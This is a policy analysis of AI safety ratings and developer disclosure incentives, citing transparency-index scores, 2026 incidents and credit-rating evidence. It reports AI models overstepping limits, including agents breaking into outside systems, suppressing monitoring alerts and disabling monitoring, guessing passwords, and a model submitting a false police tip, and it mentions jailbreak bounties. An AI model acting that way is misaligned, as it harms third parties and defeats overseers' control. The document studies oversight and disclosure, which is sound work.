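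The average score rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to about 40 in 2025. The set of companies also changed, and only nine appear in both of the last two editions, so the averages alone don't show that companies became more open and then much less so.

| Company | 2024 | 2025 | Change | Wrote its own report for 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | 64 | 95 | +31 | Yes |
| Writer | 56 | 72 | +16 | Yes |
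| AI21 Labs | 75 | 66 | −9 | Yes |
| Anthropic | 51 | 46 | −5 | No |
| Google | 47 | 41 | −6 | Yes |
| Amazon | 41 | 39 | −2 | Yes |
| OpenAI | 49 | 35 | −14 | Yes |
| Meta | 60 | 31 | −29 | Yes |
| Mistral | 55 | 18 | −37 | No |

These nine averaged 55 in 2024 and 49 in 2025, a fall of 6 points, while the index as a whole fell 17. The other 11 points come from the change in membership. Five developers that had averaged about 63 left the index, and four newcomers (Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI) averaged about 22. Within the nine, however, two companies rose sharply while the other seven fell by an average of about 15 points.

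Some of that fall is probably due to harder questions. Wan and colleagues rewrote the indicators for 2025, making some of the general ones more specific and adding topics such as the cost of building the model. One new indicator covers how far a model's training data overlaps with the tests used to evaluate it, and no company disclosed this adequately. We can't tell from the averages alone how many points companies lost because of the new questions. Rescoring the same companies on the indicators that didn't change would give a better estimate.

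A third change was who supplied the information. In 2024 all 14 companies wrote reports for the index, but in 2025 the Stanford team collected the information itself for six of the 13. Those six scored 25 on average, and the seven that wrote their own reports averaged 54. Companies with more to show are presumably more willing to write a report, so this gap overstates how much writing one raises a score. The lack of a report could still explain part of the sharp drop in Mistral's score, but not the one in Meta's, because Meta did submit a report.

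Wan and colleagues conclude that the progress made in 2024 has reversed, and they found companies that had stopped disclosing information they used to disclose. AI21 Labs, for example, published the computing power, energy use and carbon emissions behind its model in 2024 but not in 2025. This is better evidence of a retreat than the average, because it compares the same company's answers to nearly the same question. The safest conclusion is that several large developers became less open, though by much less than the headline figure suggests.

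### Promises, documents and findings

A rater can give a developer marks for promising to disclose, for publishing a document, or for the defects it admits in that document. Promises are the easiest to check and the least informative about defects. Of the ten information-sharing indicators in the AI Safety Index, three record whether a company or its leaders have signed something: the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, the commitments from the 2024 AI summit in Seoul, and a 2025 statement calling for a ban on superintelligence. Z.ai and Mistral signed the Seoul commitments, which include a promise to publish a safety framework, but neither has published one. Two more indicators record whether the company filled in a questionnaire, one for the G7 and one for the institute that publishes the index.

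Companies that signed the White House commitments did not always visibly keep them. In August 2025, Wang and colleagues scored 16 companies on whether they had visibly done what they promised. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, but the average was only a little over half, and 11 companies scored zero on their promise to protect model weights, the files that contain a trained model. Some of those 11 may protect their weights well without saying publicly how they do it.

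Publishing a document is worth more than signing a pledge, but the document may contain very little. Stelling and colleagues graded twelve safety frameworks in December 2025 and gave them scores from 8% to 35%. They calculated that a company could reach 52% just by adopting the best practices in its rivals' frameworks. Their criteria reward precise promises, such as a numerical limit on the risk a company will accept. Such promises make it easier to catch a company that breaks them, which may help with honesty later. But a framework's score would be the same whether the company reported every fault it found or none. The Future of Life Institute also used indicators and evidence from Stelling's organisation, SaferAI, for its own safety frameworks domain, so agreement between the two ratings is weaker confirmation than it looks.

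Bug bounties, which pay outsiders to find flaws, are a harder case. Anthropic offers up to $35,000 for a new universal jailbreak, a single method that gets past a model's safeguards on many questions. OpenAI offered $25,000 for the first universal jailbreak to defeat GPT-5.5's biological safeguards. Both require participants to keep their findings confidential, probably with good reason. Such a programme deserves credit for looking for defects, and perhaps for fixing them, but not for reporting them, because the public may never learn what it found.

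A developer's admissions are the hardest thing to rate, because the rater would need to know what the developer left out. The institute acknowledges that it cannot independently verify companies' claims and has to assume that official reports are truthful. Stanford's index gets slightly further by giving points for publishing the code and prompts behind an evaluation, which let outsiders repeat it. This is a good test of candour for ordinary faults, since a developer that publishes its prompts can't easily misreport the results. But for a fault like Alder's, the prompts would be instructions for misuse, so Alder would have good reason to forgo the points.

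The institute also advises each company on how to improve its grade with what it calls "relatively modest effort". It tells Meta to strengthen whistleblower protections, xAI to test for more dangerous capabilities, and several companies to publish a safety framework. It asks OpenAI to commit to notifying authorities when a model crosses a risk threshold. The institute does not advise any company to publish more of its known defects. A developer that followed all of this advice would probably become safer and better governed, but could still omit its most embarrassing test result from the model card.

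### Whether ratings have changed conduct

The Future of Life Institute says it wants to create "reputational pressure to meet higher standards". The best evidence that a rating can do this comes from Stanford's 2024 edition. The team scored companies on what was already public in 2023, but asked them to submit reports in 2024. Companies made new information public on 16.6 indicators on average, and every company that appeared in both editions released something new. For AI21 Labs, Aleph Alpha and Writer, new information made up about half of their points. Wan and colleagues add that companies set up internal processes to prepare their reports. The companies probably would not have released all this at the same time if nobody had asked.

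But the companies mostly released information that was safe to release. The new material mostly covered human labour in preparing training data, computing power, and the rules for users. Several companies, for instance, clarified that they did not use human labour to create training data, which is not a damaging admission. This roughly matches the disclosure models in the previous section, which predict that a rating can lead developers to reveal facts that do them little harm. It is very little evidence of whether a point on an index would persuade a developer to disclose a fault that could lead to a lawsuit.

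Answers to the institute's survey are weaker evidence, because a company can answer a survey without changing anything else. In December 2025, *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* (Cumming, 2025) reported that five companies had taken part "for the first time". This may mean that as many as five had never taken part before, because the 2026 report implies that xAI had already answered earlier surveys. In 2026 five of nine companies answered, compared with five of eight in 2025, and xAI was no longer among them. Max Tegmark, who chairs the institute, told Axios in *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* that the survey was already affecting companies' internal discussions. He may be right, but he has an interest in saying so.

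However, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped earlier promises to pause development if their models approached certain danger thresholds. In February 2026, for instance, Anthropic replaced binding commitments with recommendations for the whole industry that it does not promise to follow alone. One reviewer wrote that this retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". Anthropic still got the highest grade for its framework, a B-, and kept its overall C+, so a company concerned about its grade would have had little reason to regret the decision.

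If Anthropic no longer meant to pause on its own, saying so was more candid than leaving the old promise in place. A rater should not lower the company's disclosure grade for the change, because that would encourage companies to keep public promises they have privately given up. It could reasonably lower the safety grade, since the public has lost a protection.

Wan and colleagues suggest that ratings have had little effect on large companies because these companies want to avoid a very low ranking but have little incentive to get a very high one. The five members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, that they scored (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI) all finished in the middle of the 2025 index. The companies that scored highest, IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, sell mainly to other businesses, whose purchasing staff may well ask for the kind of information the index covers.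 If so, a rating will influence a developer more when its customers read it, and general publicity may stop putting pressure on a company once its score is average.

### Why scores before and after cannot settle the cause

If a company's grade for openness rises after the first edition of an index, the index may have caused the rise, but so may many other things. xAI began publishing its system prompts, the standing instructions that shape a chatbot's behaviour, after two scandals in 2025 over unauthorised changes to them. The institute's staff now record those prompts as evidence of transparency, and someone who looked only at the scores could easily credit the index. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI published or updated safety frameworks as legal deadlines approached in the United States and Europe. Meta rose from sixth to fourth place in 2026 after changing the leadership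 of its AI work.

The way developers are rated also changes. The institute added two indicators, one company and one reviewer in its latest edition, and Stanford's team rewrote most of its checklist a year earlier. Each rated model is also new, so a company that scored well last year has to make its disclosures again.

The same problem applies in reverse to falling scores. The retreat from promises to pause doesn't prove that ratings have no effect, because without ratings the companies might have retreated sooner or further. A researcher could test this by comparing rated developers with similar unrated ones, but there are hardly any. The leading companies all appear in at least one index, and the smaller ones have different customers and legal duties.

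Documents that companies write specially for a rating partly avoid this problem, which is why the 2024 reports are more convincing than the change in the average. A rater could also create its own comparison by drawing up twenty new indicators, announcing ten of them, chosen at random, a year in advance, and scoring all twenty at the end of the year. If companies improved more on the ten they knew about, the rating would be the most likely cause. The improvement might still be cosmetic, so at least some of the indicators should concern findings that are damaging to publish.

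### A rater with a cause of its own

The Future of Life Institute grades AI developers and also campaigns on AI policy. According to Cumming's page, it launched a multimillion-dollar campaign for AI regulation in February 2026, and the statement calling for a ban on superintelligence is one of its projects. Under information sharing, the index nevertheless gives companies credit for supporting that statement, for answering the institute's survey, and for their record on safety regulation. Axios pointed out that several of the reviewers also hold strong views about the dangers of advanced AI.

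Critics can reasonably object that a company's grade may depend partly on whether it agrees with its grader. The institute's position may also discourage disclosure, because a developer that describes a serious fault to it knows it is giving material to an organisation that wants strict limits on its business. The developer might speak more freely to a rater that does not campaign, even one that graded more harshly.

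In the institute's defence, it publishes the evidence behind the grades, and the outside experts who assign them volunteer their time. The indicator on the superintelligence statement also seems to have carried little weight. Z.ai, the only company whose chief executive had signed, got a D for information sharing, while Anthropic got a B+ although none of its leaders had signed. Stanford's index has no such indicator but gives a similar ranking. Of the eight companies in both, Anthropic comes first in each, and xAI and Mistral are among the bottom three. This is somewhat reassuring, but both teams rely heavily on the same company documents and could share blind spots.

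Mistral made a more specific complaint, telling Axios that the index penalises companies that release their models' weights for anyone to use and modify. This is partly true. One indicator measures whether a company stops users from removing a model's safeguards through further training, which is very hard to do once the weights are public. But the institute's opinions about open models can't entirely explain Mistral's low grade, because Mistral also scored just 18 on Stanford's index, where companies earn a point for releasing weights and open developers tend to do better than closed ones.

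A university index can have conflicts of interest as well. Kevin Klyman, one of the leaders of Stanford's 2025 edition, took a job at Google in October 2025. The team had already finalised the scores, and Wan and colleagues disclosed the move and had a colleague review his contributions. The institute could easily make a similar disclosure by publishing its reviewers' individual grades without names. It currently keeps them confidential, so nobody outside can check whether some reviewers consistently mark down companies that oppose regulation. Anonymous grades would at least show how far the reviewers disagree, and whether a company's place depends on one or two of them.

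## What disclosure has cost AI developers outside the ratings

Present ratings hardly reward or punish a developer for admitting a defect, so its decision to disclose depends mostly on how it expects courts, governments, customers and the press to react. Between July and November 2026, developers disclosed an unusual number of incidents, and in most of the serious ones a model under test had got into someone else's computers. The reactions to these disclosures give some real dates and a few real figures for the disclosure condition, which compares what a developer loses by reporting a defect with what it can expect to lose by concealing it.

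### OpenAI and the Hugging Face break-in

Hugging Face announced on 16 July that an autonomous AI agent had attacked it, and OpenAI revealed five days later that its own models were responsible (Arnold and Llerena, 2026, *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*). OpenAI was therefore choosing whether to identify itself as the source of a break-in that was already public, so the case is weak evidence of what a developer does about a defect nobody else has noticed.

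It is better evidence of what may follow. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, announced an investigation in September and sued OpenAI on 16 November. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that he accuses the company of ignoring warning signs, monitoring its experiments badly and misleading the public about its safety practices. Huo's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026), for NPR, reports that he called the attack "entirely foreseeable".

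Bonta is seeking civil penalties of $2,500 for each violation by each of two defendants, the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC. He alleges that OpenAI lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. If a court counted one violation per incident, the penalties would total about $400,000, which is trivial for a company of OpenAI's size. Counting every misled user would produce a much larger sum. Bonta is also asking for any profits from the alleged violations and for orders that would change how OpenAI works, and these could cost it far more than the penalties.

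Some of the material in the complaint came from OpenAI's own publications. Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, notes that Bonta cited the company's October report that agents used inside OpenAI had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. Bonta also cited OpenAI research published a month later, which found that models become harder to supervise as they become more capable. A cautious lawyer at a rival developer could easily conclude that publishing less is safer. OpenAI told Boone that it had made "an extensive and transparent effort" since the attack, and that the suit seemed to single it out for a problem every major developer has found.

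However, Bonta also accuses OpenAI of disclosing too little. He alleges that it acknowledged the 80-plus incidents to his investigators but had told the public about only 27. *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) reports that he also accuses the company of refusing to give his office details of all the incidents it knew about. If the numbers are right, OpenAI had published at most a third of the incidents. Outsiders can almost never see what share of its known faults a developer reports, and this estimate required an investigation with subpoenas. No court has tested the figure yet, and OpenAI may have had defensible reasons for leaving some incidents out, for example if many were minor or repeated the same fault.

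The lawsuit could make developers either more or less likely to disclose defects. In the invented example used earlier, disclosure cost a developer $25 million and getting caught cost $100 million, so it reported the defect only if it thought the chance of detection was above 25%. Suppose lawsuits that draw on published reports add $20 million to the cost of disclosure. The developer now reports only if it thinks that chance is above 45%. But if the same lawsuits also raise the cost of getting caught to $180 million, the threshold falls back to 25%. The decision depends on the ratio between the two costs, and therefore on whether prosecutors and judges are more lenient with a company that came forward. It is too early to tell from the California case whether they are, and we may never find out from it if the two sides settle.

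### Anthropic's incidents, which nobody else had noticed

Anthropic's disclosures are a harder test of the condition. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that OpenAI's announcement had prompted the review in which Anthropic found its three break-ins. Anthropic published the results nine days after that announcement. Its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) encouraged other developers to do similar reviews. OpenAI's admission therefore led to Anthropic's. This benefited the public, but neither the AI Safety Index nor Stanford's index has an indicator for such a benefit.

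Anthropic's review was incomplete because the company wanted to disclose quickly. It used an automated search of roughly 141,000 transcripts, the records of what its models did in each test, and the search missed some that it should have covered. Anthropic found the missing transcripts in August while assembling records for METR, a research organisation that had agreed to investigate independently but had not yet started work on the files. The transcripts contained a fourth break-in, from January. The company then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked suspicious, and found nothing else as serious.

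Anthropic also withdrew part of its explanation. In July it had described the break-ins as closer to operational failures than to misalignment (behaviour that departs from what the developer intended). Its models had been told they were in a simulation and seemed to believe it. By September, Anthropic had rerun parts of the incidents with altered evidence and concluded that the models were reckless and interpreted the evidence in whatever way let them continue. It said it should not have made such strong claims in July, and blamed its wish to disclose promptly. A rater that marked Anthropic down for this correction would teach developers to say nothing until they were certain, even though the victims of a break-in need to know early.

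The clearest cost to Anthropic was internal. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reported that the company also moved teams to security work and did not let them return to their old jobs until they had met set criteria. That must have been expensive, but the expense came mostly from fixing the problem, and a company that took the problem seriously without disclosing it would have paid it too. Counting it as a cost of disclosure would overstate that cost, although the publicity may have made it harder for Anthropic to do less.

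On 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent an invented tip about an unsolved homicide through a Philadelphia police website. Anthropic had set the model to make up and perform tasks on randomly chosen web pages. Associated Press' *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reported that the police found out only when Anthropic told them. The website had marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it. If Anthropic had kept quiet, the police would almost certainly never have learned that an AI model wrote it.

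Anthropic published the case on 9 October with several others, including some that involved US government websites. It said in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) that the cases had minimal real-world impact, and that it had briefed the White House and notified each agency. The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026). Some coverage emphasised the anger of the police, such as Landymore's *Police Furious After an Anthropic AI Model Submitted a Bogus Tip* (2026). Conrad Stosz of Transluce, an AI oversight lab, found it "encouraging" that Anthropic had volunteered the information, but thought that it underlined the need for independent verification.

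The police complaint combined two delays that a rater should separate. Anthropic discovered the tip on 28 September, 72 days after the model sent it, and told the police nine days later (ten, according to Anthropic's own report). Nearly all of the delay therefore came from Anthropic's failure to check what the model had sent, and only the last nine days involved a decision about whether and when to report. A rater could reasonably criticise Anthropic for poor monitoring and still give it a good mark for candour.

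Telling the police also meant giving up control over how and when the incident became public. CBS News' *Philadelphia police say website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI* quotes a police statement describing Anthropic's report as forthcoming. Once a developer notifies a victim, the victim can go public, so a developer that wants to conceal an incident has to conceal it from the victim too. But victims often want incidents kept quiet as well. Anthropic left out the names of the organisations involved, partly at their request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems.

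The disclosure condition suggests that Anthropic should have concealed the tip, because detection was unlikely and bad press was predictable. Principle or the risk of leaks may explain why it didn't, as with the July break-ins, but Anthropic may also have had a political motive. It supports a coordinated slowdown in the development of the most advanced models, and it used the break-ins to argue for one in its September report. Evidence that its own models misbehave supports that argument. A developer that opposes regulation would not benefit in this way, so Anthropic's willingness to disclose may be a poor guide to what its rivals will do.

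### Developers that published late or only when asked

Google handled a similar incident differently. In May, during an outside firm's cybersecurity test, its Gemini model guessed passwords and got into websites belonging to three real companies. Google disclosed this only in September, after the *Wall Street Journal* had approached it. Bot Mutiny's *Google Says Gemini Guessed Its Way Into Three Real Companies' Websites* (2026) relays Google's explanation that the model mistook the websites for part of the test and stopped each time. Google considered this mistaken identity, not misalignment, so it had seen no reason to announce it.

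That explanation may be sincere, but raters should not accept it as a rule. Anthropic also said at first that its models had broken into real targets because they mistook them for simulated ones. If it had applied Google's test in July, it could have decided there was nothing to report, and outsiders might never have seen the evidence that changed its mind by September. A rater should therefore define a reportable incident by what happened, such as a model entering a system without permission, and consider the cause later. Otherwise a developer can decide not to report an incident when it knows least about the cause, and outsiders can't check that decision.

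Google got some bad press for its silence. Sabin (2026), in *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap*, described Google as one of the only AI labs that had not disclosed a security lapse. TechSpot also wrote, in the headline of *Gemini hacked three companies during security tests*, that Google "kept it quiet for months". This coverage seems no worse than what Anthropic got for coming forward about the police tip.

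Late or missing documents have done developers little visible harm. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025) reports that Google published the model card and technical report for Gemini 2.5 significantly late, and that British lawmakers questioned whether it had kept its public commitments. Google's score on Stanford's index fell 6 points that year, exactly the average for companies in both editions, so there is no sign that lateness lowered its score. Meta published no technical report for Llama 4, which presumably explains part of its much larger fall.

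Stanford HAI concludes that transparency depends mainly on how much each company chooses to prioritise it, not on industry-wide incentives. The large differences in transparency between companies suggest this, but they may also partly reflect demand, since the companies have different customers.

### When a reported flaw closes down a product

The most serious consequence for a developer outside the ratings may be losing permission to sell its model. *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026) reports that days after Claude Fable 5 launched, the US government shut down access to it because of an alleged narrow jailbreak concerning cyberattacks. If a single flaw can take a flagship model off the market, a developer that finds one has a strong reason to fix it without disclosing it.

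Anthropic nevertheless responded by becoming more open about that kind of flaw. It set up a channel where anyone can report a cyber jailbreak of Fable 5 without signing a confidentiality agreement. People who use it can warn other developers and can publish their findings once the timing is agreed. Anthropic's bounty programme for chemical and biological jailbreaks remains confidential. Barton-Cooper and Gleave think that external pressure explains the difference, since the risks are severe in both areas. They may be right, and this is one of the few cases in which the same company treated two kinds of defect differently at the same time. But a published method for making a weapon can't be patched the way software can, which might justify more secrecy about chemical and biological jailbreaks whatever the government does.

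The two also argue that developers may ignore reports from outsiders for fear of creating evidence of negligence. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper emailed xAI, now SpaceXAI, about a jailbreak that had produced step-by-step guidance on a chemical weapon, and got only an automated reply. Nobody outside the company knows whether lawyers, understaffing or a neglected inbox explains the lack of a further response. A rater can still treat an unanswered report as evidence that the developer had a chance to learn of the defect. This makes it harder for a developer to benefit from claiming ignorance, and the rater needs only a copy of the email. Both writers have an interest here, since they find jailbreaks or lead people who do, but the proposal does not depend on their motives.

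### Separating the cost of candour from the cost of the incident

The break-ins and the false tip differ in who made them public and in how likely they would have been to come out if the developer had said nothing.

| Incident | Who made it public | Delay | Likely to come out anyway? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI models break into Hugging Face | Hugging Face, then OpenAI | OpenAI spoke 5 days after Hugging Face | Yes |
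| Anthropic models break into three organisations | Anthropic | Months after the break-ins | Probably not |
| Fourth Anthropic break-in, January | Anthropic | About 8 months | Probably not, until METR was due to see the records |
| False tip to Philadelphia police | Anthropic and the police | 83 days | Almost certainly not |
| Gemini enters three companies' websites | Google, after a newspaper asked | About 4 months | Yes, as it turned out |

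None of these cases isolates the effect of candour, because outsiders react to both the incident and the admission. Isolating it would require two equally serious incidents, one that the developer reported and one that someone else exposed. The Google and Anthropic incidents come closest, but Anthropic's models did much more damage. One of them uploaded a malicious software package that 15 outside systems installed, and then used a stolen password to get into a security company's database. Google's story also came out in September, when readers had already heard several like it.

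California's decision to sue OpenAI also doesn't show whether candour protected Anthropic. Anthropic had voluntarily disclosed its incidents and agreed to give METR wide access, while Bonta says that OpenAI obstructed his investigation. But about 700 of OpenAI's agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face, according to the complaint, whereas each of Anthropic's incidents involved a single copy of a model working alone. Bonta might have treated the two companies differently even if they had been equally open.

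Share prices are little help in measuring what disclosure costs. Anthropic was still a private company when it made its disclosures between July and October, so it had no daily share price. Google and Meta have traded shares, but each company is so large that a few guessed passwords or a missing technical report would hardly affect the price compared with everything else that moves it. Any effect on sales would also be hard to identify, because customers who leave after an incident seldom say whether they left because of the incident or the announcement.

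An experiment could better isolate the effect of disclosure, because it would keep the seriousness of the fault constant, which none of the real cases does. A researcher could show purchasing staff at hospitals or banks a description of a model and its faults, and vary only whether the developer or a journalist had revealed them. If the staff were more willing to buy when the developer had revealed the faults, candour would have some commercial value, though their answers might not match what they would do with real budgets.

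Outsiders have some chance of finding what a developer has not reported. Freedman and Hadfield argued that the public knew of the July incidents only because the companies chose to disclose them. Since then, however, a newspaper has exposed Google's, and a subpoena has apparently revealed dozens of OpenAI's. In August the UK AI Security Institute reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during one of the institute's own tests, as Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) acknowledges. Nobody can say how likely outsiders are to find an unreported incident, because the ones that stay hidden can't be counted.

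### When the law requires a report

Three American state laws, California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315, require developers of the most advanced models to report a "critical safety incident", which all three define identically. Three of the definition's four categories apply only if someone has already suffered harm, ranging from bodily injury to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or over $1 billion in damage.

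The fourth category covers a model that deceives its own developer. Arnold and Llerena, who wrote in the month of the Hugging Face break-in, applied it to that case and found every part of the definition uncertain:

- The model must use deceptive techniques against the developer to get around its controls or monitoring. OpenAI's models evaded restrictions and went after stolen answers, but they may simply have used every available means to finish the task, without trying to hide anything.
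- This must happen outside an evaluation designed to elicit such behaviour. OpenAI was testing whether its models could carry out cyberattacks, but it had not designed the test to see whether they would escape and attack a real company.
- The behaviour must demonstrate a materially increased risk of catastrophe. Arnold and Llerena thought this the hardest part to satisfy, because nobody was hurt and the financial damage was limited.

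An incident has to meet all three conditions, so OpenAI may have had no duty to report one of the most widely discussed AI incidents of the year. The other cases seem to fit the definition even less well. Anthropic found no attempt by Claude to conceal its four break-ins. The false tip might have deceived the police, but not Anthropic. Google says that Gemini stopped when it realised its mistake. The OpenAI agents that suppressed alerts and disabled monitoring inside the company got much less attention but may fit best, although a lawyer could still dispute the risk of catastrophe.

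Arnold and Llerena point out that this gets the order wrong. Officials often need a report to work out whether a model was deceptive or the risk had grown, but the developer has to answer those questions before it knows whether to file one. They would rather require short reports of anything unexpected that reveals dangerous capabilities or failed safeguards. They also warn that requiring companies to share risk assessment results, without setting a minimum standard for the assessments, would encourage them to do the assessments badly or skip them, as in the testing problem.

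The deadlines are stricter than the definition. SB 53, as enacted in 2025, gives a developer 15 days after discovering a critical safety incident to report it to California's Office of Emergency Services. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. New York's RAISE Act, as signed in December 2025, sets a limit of 72 hours. If these rules had applied to the Philadelphia tip, Anthropic would have met California's deadline, since it published the case 11 days after discovering it. It would have missed New York's, unless the clock started only when it finished its technical review. Neither deadline would have covered the 72 days before Anthropic noticed the case.

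The public sees very little of what developers report. California's SB 53 exempts the reports from public-records requests, and the state's Office of Emergency Services is to publish only an anonymised summary each year, starting in 2027. The reports may not contain much anyway, since the laws require little more than a date and a brief summary, according to Arnold and Llerena. Some states also limit what officials can share from companies' assessments of how they use their models internally. A federal agency judging a national security risk could therefore be unable to read a relevant document that a state holds.

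### What a rating can add to a legal duty

Ratings can add most where the law doesn't require disclosure. Almost all the incidents described here probably fell below the legal threshold, so their developers reported them voluntarily or not at all, and credit for disclosure could have affected that choice. Companies may come to treat the statutory definition as a complete list of what they ought to report. A rater can prevent this by publishing a lower threshold, which might include any unauthorised entry into an outside system and any attempt to disable monitoring, whether or not anyone was harmed.

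For developers above the threshold, a credit for reporting would mostly reward obeying the law. It makes more sense for the rater to deduct marks for violations and give credit only for what the law does not require. The state keeps these reports confidential, so publishing the same information is still voluntary. A rater could ask each developer how many critical safety incidents it has reported to a state and how many of those it has made public. Refusing to answer would be more suspicious than ordinary silence, because every developer knows how many reports it has filed.

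A legal duty to report also raises the cost of concealment, though SB 53 raises it only slightly. Its maximum fine of $1 million also applies to a large developer that fails to report. At a detection probability of 0.2, the fine adds at most $200,000 to the expected cost of concealment. In the invented example, that raises the total from $20 million to $20.2 million, while disclosure still costs $25 million, so the penalty alone would not change the developer's decision. A rating that gave the lowest disclosure grade for a proven failure to report might add more to the cost of concealment, provided that customers or regulators acted on the grade.

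Developers have also begun to write their own reporting rules. Anthropic says it is setting up a regular process with clear criteria for what it will report and when, and OpenAI told Boone that it has created a framework for identifying agents that depart from its instructions or goals. A rater can hold a company to rules like these even where no statute applies. To do so, it would need to know when each incident happened, when the developer discovered it and when the developer first told anyone outside. The time from occurrence to discovery measures how well the developer monitors its models. The time from discovery to disclosure, which is the only interval that state deadlines cover, measures how quickly it admits what it finds.

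## Who pays the rater: evidence from credit ratings

A rater needs skilled staff and access to a developer's records to work out when the developer discovered an incident and whom it told first, and somebody has to pay for both. Bond raters at first charged the investors who read their ratings, and later the companies they rated. One large agency switched from charging investors to charging companies while its main rival was rating the same bonds, which gives economists an unusually clean comparison.

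### How bond issuers came to pay

A bond is a loan that investors can trade, and a credit rating is an opinion on whether the borrower, or issuer, will repay it. For about sixty years after the first ratings in 1909, the agencies sold these opinions to investors in manuals. In the early 1970s they began to charge the issuers instead. According to White, in *Credit Rating Agencies and the Financial Crisis*, nobody has established why. One explanation is that photocopiers let investors copy a friend's manual instead of buying one. Another is that the bankruptcy of the Penn Central railroad in 1970 shocked the bond market and made issuers willing to pay an agency to vouch for them.

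By then regulators had also made ratings hard to do without. In 1936 they barred American banks from buying bonds classed as speculative in recognised rating manuals, and insurance and pension regulators later used ratings in similar ways. In 1975 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) drew up an official list of rating agencies, starting with Moody's, Standard & Poor's (S&P) and Fitch. An issuer that paid one of these agencies was therefore buying access to large investors as well as an opinion.

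Charging issuers for credit ratings can distort them in two ways. An agency may inflate its ratings to win business, or an issuer may approach several agencies and publish only the most favourable rating, a practice called ratings shopping.

### What happened when Standard & Poor's switched

Moody's began charging issuers in 1970, while S&P charged investors until July 1974, when it also switched to charging issuers. *Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) compares the two agencies' ratings of the same corporate bonds, issued between 1971 and 1978. A recession, or a change in the kind of company that borrows, should have affected both agencies' ratings. If S&P's ratings rose relative to Moody's just after S&P switched, the change of payer is the most likely reason.

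Moody's ratings were higher than S&P's before the switch, but afterwards there was no difference. Jiang and colleagues estimate that S&P's ratings rose by an average of about 20% of a rating category, equivalent to one bond in five moving up a whole category with the rest unchanged. The rise lowered the interest rate by about 0.1 percentage points and saved the issuer $51,000 a year in 1974 dollars, which implies a bond of about $51 million.

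S&P's ratings rose only for bonds that were likely to bring in higher fees or that had weaker credit, where the agency or the issuer had most to gain from a better grade. If S&P had simply adopted a more generous method, ratings of other bonds should have risen too. An agency can apparently be strict with most of its clients and lenient with the ones that matter most to it. For an assessor of leading AI developers, every client might matter that much.

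The comparison is limited because nobody assigned the payers at random, whereas researchers later did so with pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat. The comparison also measures S&P against Moody's, which was already charging issuers, so it does not show which agency's ratings were more accurate. S&P might have raised its grades because it had learned something good about the companies.

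### What a company tells a rater it has hired

Bonsall (2014), in *The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties*, argues that this is roughly what happened. When an issuer-paid agency was more optimistic, the company tended to be more profitable later. Issuer-paid ratings also became more accurate and more timely predictors of default, relative to investor-paid ones. If the agencies had been doing favours for paying clients, their ratings should have become worse at predicting both profits and defaults.

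Bonsall's explanation is that a contract between agency and issuer gives the agency better access to information the issuer does not publish. A company might, for example, show the agency a budget or a deal still under negotiation. The rating then reflects information that investors never see.

This may be the most useful finding in the credit rating literature for anyone who wants developers to disclose defects. Alder, for example, could tell an assessor bound to secrecy which fictional framing gets its model to help with a pathogen, and the assessor could lower Alder's safety grade without explaining how the attack works. Readers could then see the risk reflected in the grade, even though Alder cannot safely describe the defect in its model card.

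Companies presumably share good news with their raters more readily than bad news. A rater that hears mostly good news will give higher grades, and it may also predict better because it can tell strong companies from average ones. Jiang and Bonsall could therefore both be right, but neither shows that companies disclosed their worst problems.

A rater paid by developers can be lenient and still give more reliable passes than a rater with no access to the models. Suppose 50 of 100 models have a serious fault. The rater with no access finds 20 of the faults and passes the other 80 models, so 30 of its 80 passes (38%) are wrong. The paid rater gets full access and finds 45 of the faults, but passes 15 of those models anyway to keep its clients happy. It passes 70 models, including 5 whose faults it missed and 15 whose faults it ignored, so 29% of its passes are wrong. It would have to ignore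 25 of the 45 faults it found before its passes became as unreliable as those of the rater with no access.

That calculation counts all faults equally, which makes the soft rater look better than it should. In practice, the developer with the most dangerous fault, or the largest account, would push hardest for a pass. The benefit also comes from the access rather than the payment. A law could give a rater the same access whoever paid, as the FRONTIER Act would for the largest developers. But a company that hands over records under a legal duty may be less helpful about explaining them.

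Later evidence on speed is less favourable to issuer-pays. *Who Should Pay for Credit Ratings and How?* (Kashyap and Kovrijnykh, 2013) cites a comparison of Moody's with Rapid Ratings, a small agency that investors pay by subscription, in which Moody's was slower to reflect bad news. The comparison covers only two agencies, which differ in much more than who pays them, but it suggests that any speed advantage issuer-pays had in the 1970s did not last.

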